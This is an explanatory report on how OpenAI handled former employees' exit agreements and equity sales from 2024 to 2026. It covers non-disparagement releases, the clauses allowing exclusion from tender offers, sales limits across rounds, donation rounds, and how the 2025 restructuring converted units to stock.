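OpenAI's first remedy was Altman's offer to deal with worried former employees individually. Slashdot's *OpenAI Releases Former Employees From Controversial Exit Agreements*, citing CNBC, reports that days later OpenAI sent former employees a memo, which it also shared with current staff. In the memo, OpenAI acknowledged that people might have heard they needed to sign to keep their vested units. It repeated its promise to Vox not to cancel those units and said it would not enforce the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms.

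OpenAI made an exception for mutual non-disparagement clauses, in which it had also promised not to disparage the employee. In a comment on *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, Piper wrote that the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, and probably the former staff who lead Anthropic.

The post found more than 500 people who might have signed the agreements but only five who had publicly reported being free of them, and inferred that OpenAI had probably not written to everyone. But about half a dozen former employees whom Piper had interviewed earlier, along with many others, told her that OpenAI had released them, and nobody had told her otherwise. People who signed before 2019 did not reliably receive an email, but could get a release by asking.

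Public silence was poor evidence in any case, because the duty to keep the agreement secret could outlast the ban on criticism. One person who had worked at OpenAI in 2017 received an email lifting only the non-disparagement and non-solicitation terms. They asked the company for permission before mentioning that the agreement existed.

In some emails, OpenAI wrote that it "does not intend to enforce the Agreement", which is weaker than releasing people from it. Paragraph 19 of the General Release allows changes only in a document signed by both sides, and the former employee at METR questioned whether an email was enough. Even so, OpenAI would have struggled to sue someone for speaking after telling them in writing that it would not enforce the ban.

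In July 2024, whistleblowers complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements discouraged staff from reporting problems and made them give up whistleblower awards. Paragraph 5 of the General Release lets former employees give information to government agencies but makes them waive any money that results. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, bars large AI developers from using contracts to stop certain safety staff from reporting catastrophic risks to the authorities, but it does not ban non-disparagement clauses in general. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that twenty House Democrats asked Altman in October 2026 to protect OpenAI whistleblowers, though the request had no legal force.

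## Could OpenAI stop former employees from selling, and what are the rules now?

In 2024 OpenAI could stop former employees from selling their vested units, and it threatened to do this to at least one. That June it promised former staff nearly the same selling terms as current staff. OpenAI seems to have kept that promise in the sale rounds since then, though little is public about the latest one.

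### How two clauses could make units unsaleable

Section 7.2(a) of OpenAI's Aestas agreement banned transfers of units without the company's consent. The ban also covered indirect transfers and the "economics" of the units, so an employee could not keep the units in name and privately sell the right to the payouts. Section 7.1(e) made any such sale void and kept it out of the company's books.

These rules refer to a "Member", but they also covered former employees, who were only Assignees. Section 7.8 let Assignees transfer units only under the terms of section 7 and bound them to every term that benefited the company.

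The usual way to sell was through a tender offer that OpenAI GP, as the Manager, had organised or approved under section 7.9. The Manager decided who could sell units and who could buy them, how many could be sold, when, and at what price. Section 7.9 did not require OpenAI to hold a tender offer, treat holders equally, or give a reason for leaving someone out.

Suppose a former employee found a buyer willing to pay $3 million for their vested units. OpenAI could refuse consent to the sale under section 7.2 and leave the person out of every tender offer under section 7.9. The former employee would still own the units, but would get money for them only if OpenAI distributed profits, bought the units back or listed on a stock exchange.

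Vox reported that the company had "absolute discretion" over who could take part in tender offers. Section 7.9 does not contain that phrase, though similar wording appears elsewhere in section 7. An excluded employee might have cited its absence in a challenge, since Delaware's implied duty of good faith can limit how a manager uses a discretionary power. But the duty mostly fills gaps in a contract, and section 7.9 plainly lets the Manager choose the sellers. The employee would probably have needed evidence that OpenAI was punishing them for something unrelated to the sale, such as public criticism.

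### The threat of exclusion

After the employee refused the first set of papers, OpenAI warned him in a second set that unless he signed, he would "not be eligible to participate in future tender events" or in any other sale that OpenAI arranged as a private company. Exit papers that CNBC saw also required sellers to comply with all applicable company policies, "as determined by OpenAI", so signing did not guarantee a place in a sale.

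As Vox pointed out, OpenAI could exclude people from sales in this way and still truthfully say it had never clawed back vested equity. Altman's May 18 promise covered cancellation but not sales.

Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson did not answer the question, but said that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price wherever they worked. In June, OpenAI gave CNBC a fuller statement, saying that all "eligible" current and former employees had been offered the chance to sell at the same price, regardless of where they worked "or what they signed at departure".

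If that is accurate, OpenAI probably never carried out the threat. The word "eligible" makes it hard to be sure, because OpenAI decided who was eligible. The statement also covers only the price, while former employees' main complaints were about when and how much they could sell.

### How the first three rounds worked

CNBC obtained an internal OpenAI document describing the three tender offers held between mid-2021 and March 2024. Current employees sold first, and former employees typically sold months later. In at least two of the rounds, current employees could sell up to $10 million each and former employees only $2 million. Former employees who worked for competitors sold outside the tender offers, in separate deals with either OpenAI or investors it had approved in advance.

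If a current and a former employee each held $12 million of vested units and the price never changed, the current employee could sell everything in two rounds under a $10 million limit, while the former employee would need six under a $2 million limit. OpenAI told staff it would try to hold about one round a year. At that pace, the current employee would finish one year after the first sale and the former employee after five years.

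A rising price makes the lower limit more restrictive. If the units gain 20% between rounds, the $10 million left after the former employee's first sale grows back to $12 million before the second. At that rate, they could sell $2 million every year and still have $10 million in units after each sale. They would get richer, but most of their wealth would stay in one company they no longer work for, which might fail.

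Waiting months to sell was also risky. The third round, at a valuation of about $86 billion, was in its final stages when OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023. Clark, Holmes and Victor reported in *OpenAI's $86 Billion Share Sale in Jeopardy Following Altman Firing* that by that Saturday, three former employees who had planned to sell no longer expected the sale to happen, or expected a lower price. Altman returned within days and the round went ahead.

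OpenAI said it separated the groups to avoid delaying the sale for current employees and to learn how much they would sell before it committed to terms for people who had left. Its concern about competitors' staff was secrecy. OpenAI wrote that the law required it to share certain information with every buyer and seller in the same tender offer, and in earlier rounds this had included detailed financial data and unannounced terms of its deals with Microsoft.

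The secrecy argument reasonably justifies keeping an employee of, say, Google out of the main round. It does not explain why a former employee who had retired or joined a charity could sell only a fifth as much as a current one. The wish to serve current staff first explains that better, especially if buyers had limited money.

### Was it legal to treat competitors' staff differently?

Lawyers who spoke to CNBC disagreed. Doug Brayley of Ropes & Gray said OpenAI seemed to be "playing hardball" but was far from the only private company to do so. Larry Albukerk, who runs a firm that helps technology workers sell private stock, thought companies had a lot of latitude if the contract allowed it, but warned that treating former staff as opponents would hurt morale. Two other lawyers, who spoke anonymously, were more critical. One saw a "plausible argument" for a lawsuit over the treatment of people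 who had joined competitors, and the other called it "undue pressure".

CNBC connected this argument to a US Federal Trade Commission rule, approved in April 2024, that would have banned most non-compete agreements, including terms that penalise a worker for taking another job. The rule never took effect because a federal judge in Texas set it aside in August 2024, and the commission dropped its appeal in September 2025.

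California law gives former employees a better argument. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that restrain people from working in a lawful profession. In *Muggill v. Reuben H. Donnelley Corp.* (1965), the California Supreme Court applied that section to void a forfeiture term that a company had used to stop a retired employee's pension because he went to work for a competitor. Since January 2024, section 16600.5 has made it a civil violation for an employer to try to enforce a void non-compete, wherever the employee signed it.

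OpenAI treated former employees who joined competitors less harshly than the pension company did. They kept their units and, by OpenAI's account, could sell them at the same price through another channel. A separate channel would probably survive a legal challenge if there were a genuine reason for it. Refusing to let someone sell at all because they had joined a competitor would be much closer to the *Muggill* case. OpenAI would also have argued that Delaware law applied, which is more favourable to such terms.

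### The rules since June 2024

OpenAI changed its sale policy later in June 2024, in the same document that ruled out forced buyouts at fair market value. According to CNBC's *OpenAI walks back controversial stock sale policies*, current and former staff would have the same sales limit, and former employees working at competitors would take part in official tender offers on the same terms as other former employees.

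The one advantage current employees kept was that OpenAI would fill their orders first, and cut back those of former employees, if holders wanted to sell more than investors had agreed to buy.

The new policy left section 7.9 in place, as far as CNBC's account shows. OpenAI promised to revise its documents on forced sales, but CNBC mentions no similar promise about the Manager's power to choose who sells. Vox had called in May for OpenAI to promise never to exclude people for refusing to sign exit papers or for criticising the company, and CNBC doesn't mention that promise either. Former employees therefore had better terms, but they still depended on OpenAI choosing to honour them.

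### Did OpenAI follow its new rules?

| Round | Amount | Limit per person | Who could sell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late 2024 | Up to $1.6 billion | $10 million, but possibly less for former staff | Current and former staff with grants more than two years old |
| October 2025 | $6.6 billion | $30 million | Current and former staff who had held their equity for two years |
| August 2026 | About $7 billion | Not reported | Current and former staff |

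The late 2024 round was the first real test, because OpenAI expected it might be oversubscribed. Goldman (2024), in *Hundreds of OpenAI's current and ex-employees are about to get a huge payday*, reported that about 400 people were eligible to sell to the Japanese investor SoftBank at $210 a unit. They held $2 billion of eligible stock, and SoftBank had agreed to buy at most $1.6 billion. If everyone had tried to sell all their eligible stock, the $400 million left unsold would all have belonged to former employees.

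OpenAI guaranteed that all eligible current employees could sell the full $10 million, but it guaranteed former employees only $2 million, which had previously been their maximum. This was consistent with the June policy, but former employees had the "same sales limit" in practice only if there were enough buyers. The Chinese finance site 金融界, in *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026), put the completed 2024 sale at $1.5 billion. If that figure is exact, SoftBank had money left over and OpenAI did not need to reduce anyone's sales.

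The change apparently also benefited competitors' staff. Goldman noted that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, who left OpenAI in 2021 and helped found Anthropic, seemed to meet the criteria. Anthropic declined to comment on whether any of its employees were selling.

SoftBank separately bought $1 billion of employee shares in 2025 at a $300 billion valuation, according to Fortune (2025). The terms for former employees in that deal are not public.

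The October 2025 round was much larger. Ghaffary (2025) reported in *OpenAI valuation reaches $500 billion, topping Musk's SpaceX* that current and former employees sold $6.6 billion of equity to SoftBank, Thrive Capital and three other investors. OpenAI had raised the limit to $30 million a person at investors' request, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's internal share sale minted roughly 75 multimillionaires*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. More than 600 people sold, and about 75 reached the limit. Those 75 sold roughly $2.25 billion in total, so the others sold a little over $8 million each on average.

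OpenAI had authorised sales of up to $10.3 billion, but CNBC's *OpenAI wraps $6.6 billion share sale at $500 billion valuation* (2025) reports that only about two-thirds of that changed hands. Demand from buyers was apparently strong, so OpenAI had little reason to put current employees first. A person briefed on internal discussions told CNBC that OpenAI saw the low participation as a vote of confidence in the company. That may be partly right, but the $30 million limit also stopped some of the richest holders from selling more.

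Reports differ on who was eligible. CNBC's *OpenAI boosts size of secondary share sale to $10.3 billion* (2025) reports that people must have held their shares for more than two years, while Fortune reports that they must have worked at OpenAI for at least two years. Someone who joined in 2021 and left after eighteen months could sell under the first rule but not the second. The first rule is more likely to be correct, since The Decoder gives the same one and OpenAI had used a similar one in 2024. It also fits the two-year restriction in the anonymous notes on OpenAI's pay, which makes that restriction more credible, at least as a condition of these sales.

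In August 2026 OpenAI itself bought about $7 billion of stock from current and former employees at a valuation of $852 billion, according to CTech's *OpenAI lets employees cash out $7 billion as IPO plans remain uncertain*, which cites Bloomberg. Without the individual limits or detailed eligibility rules, an outsider cannot check whether OpenAI treated the two groups equally.

A company that both runs a share sale and buys the shares has a reason to want a low price. OpenAI used the valuation that outside investors had agreed to in its March funding round. But the following month it proposed raising money at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). It has since lowered the target to $1.25 trillion because investors were less interested than it had hoped, and it has not completed the deal. If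 it reaches $1.25 trillion, employees will have sold at about a third below that valuation. They sold voluntarily, though, and could not have known whether investors would pay more.

### Donating units to charity

OpenAI has sometimes let employees give vested equity to charity, which can bring a tax deduction and avoid the tax on a sale. Messages that CNBC saw in June 2024 suggested that future donation rounds would probably be for "active employees only", and the new sale rules that month did not address whether former employees could donate.

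OpenAI held donation rounds in 2021 and 2022 and told employees in early 2024 to expect another, but put it on hold indefinitely. It opened one in November 2025 that included former employees with eligible shares, The Verge's Field reported in *OpenAI is finally letting employees donate their equity to charity*. A source told Field that the deadline was much shorter than the 20 business days the law requires for a tender offer. Some people struggled to get tax advice in time, and some had fewer units left to give because they hadn't known the round was coming.

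### What the 2025 restructuring did to the units

OpenAI had planned the switch from units to stock since at least May 2025, according to *What OpenAI's Governance Reversal Means* (Palazzolo, Mascarenhas and Efrati). It completed the restructuring that October. The main business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company that must also pursue a stated mission. OpenAI says all stockholders share proportionally in any increase in the company's value, which rules out the old cap on payouts.

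The restructuring converted existing units into common stock, according to *A Thoughtful Approach to Liquidity at OpenAI* by Aspiriant, a wealth adviser that has OpenAI employees as clients. Newer grants are often restricted stock units, which are promises to deliver shares once conditions are met. Field's source put the fair market value at about $483 a share in November 2025, up from about $430 in the October sale. The source attributed part of the 12% rise to OpenAI owing its nonprofit a smaller portion of any future profits.

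It is less clear whether Aestas still holds employees' equity. If employees now own stock in OpenAI Group directly, the Aestas agreement's clauses on cancellation and sales probably no longer apply to them. If Aestas holds the stock on their behalf, those clauses could still apply unless OpenAI has removed them. Aspiriant's description fits direct ownership better, but it comes from a short client guide that does not mention Aestas.

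OpenAI still seems to control much of the selling. Aspiriant lists "eligibility rules for tender participation" among the features of OpenAI equity, so some document must still set those rules, whether or not it resembles section 7.9.

A public filing for a stock market listing would probably answer many of these questions, because the company has to describe its stock and any major restrictions on selling it. OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it had submitted a draft filing to the Securities and Exchange Commission (Wehner, 2026, *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages*). The draft is confidential, and OpenAI does not have to publish it until shortly before it starts marketing the shares to investors.

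EconoTimes reported on December 1, 2026 that OpenAI had moved the expected listing to the first half of 2027. After a listing, employees could sell on the open market without waiting for a tender offer. They might not be able to sell right away, because companies and their banks usually bar insiders from selling for a period, often six months.
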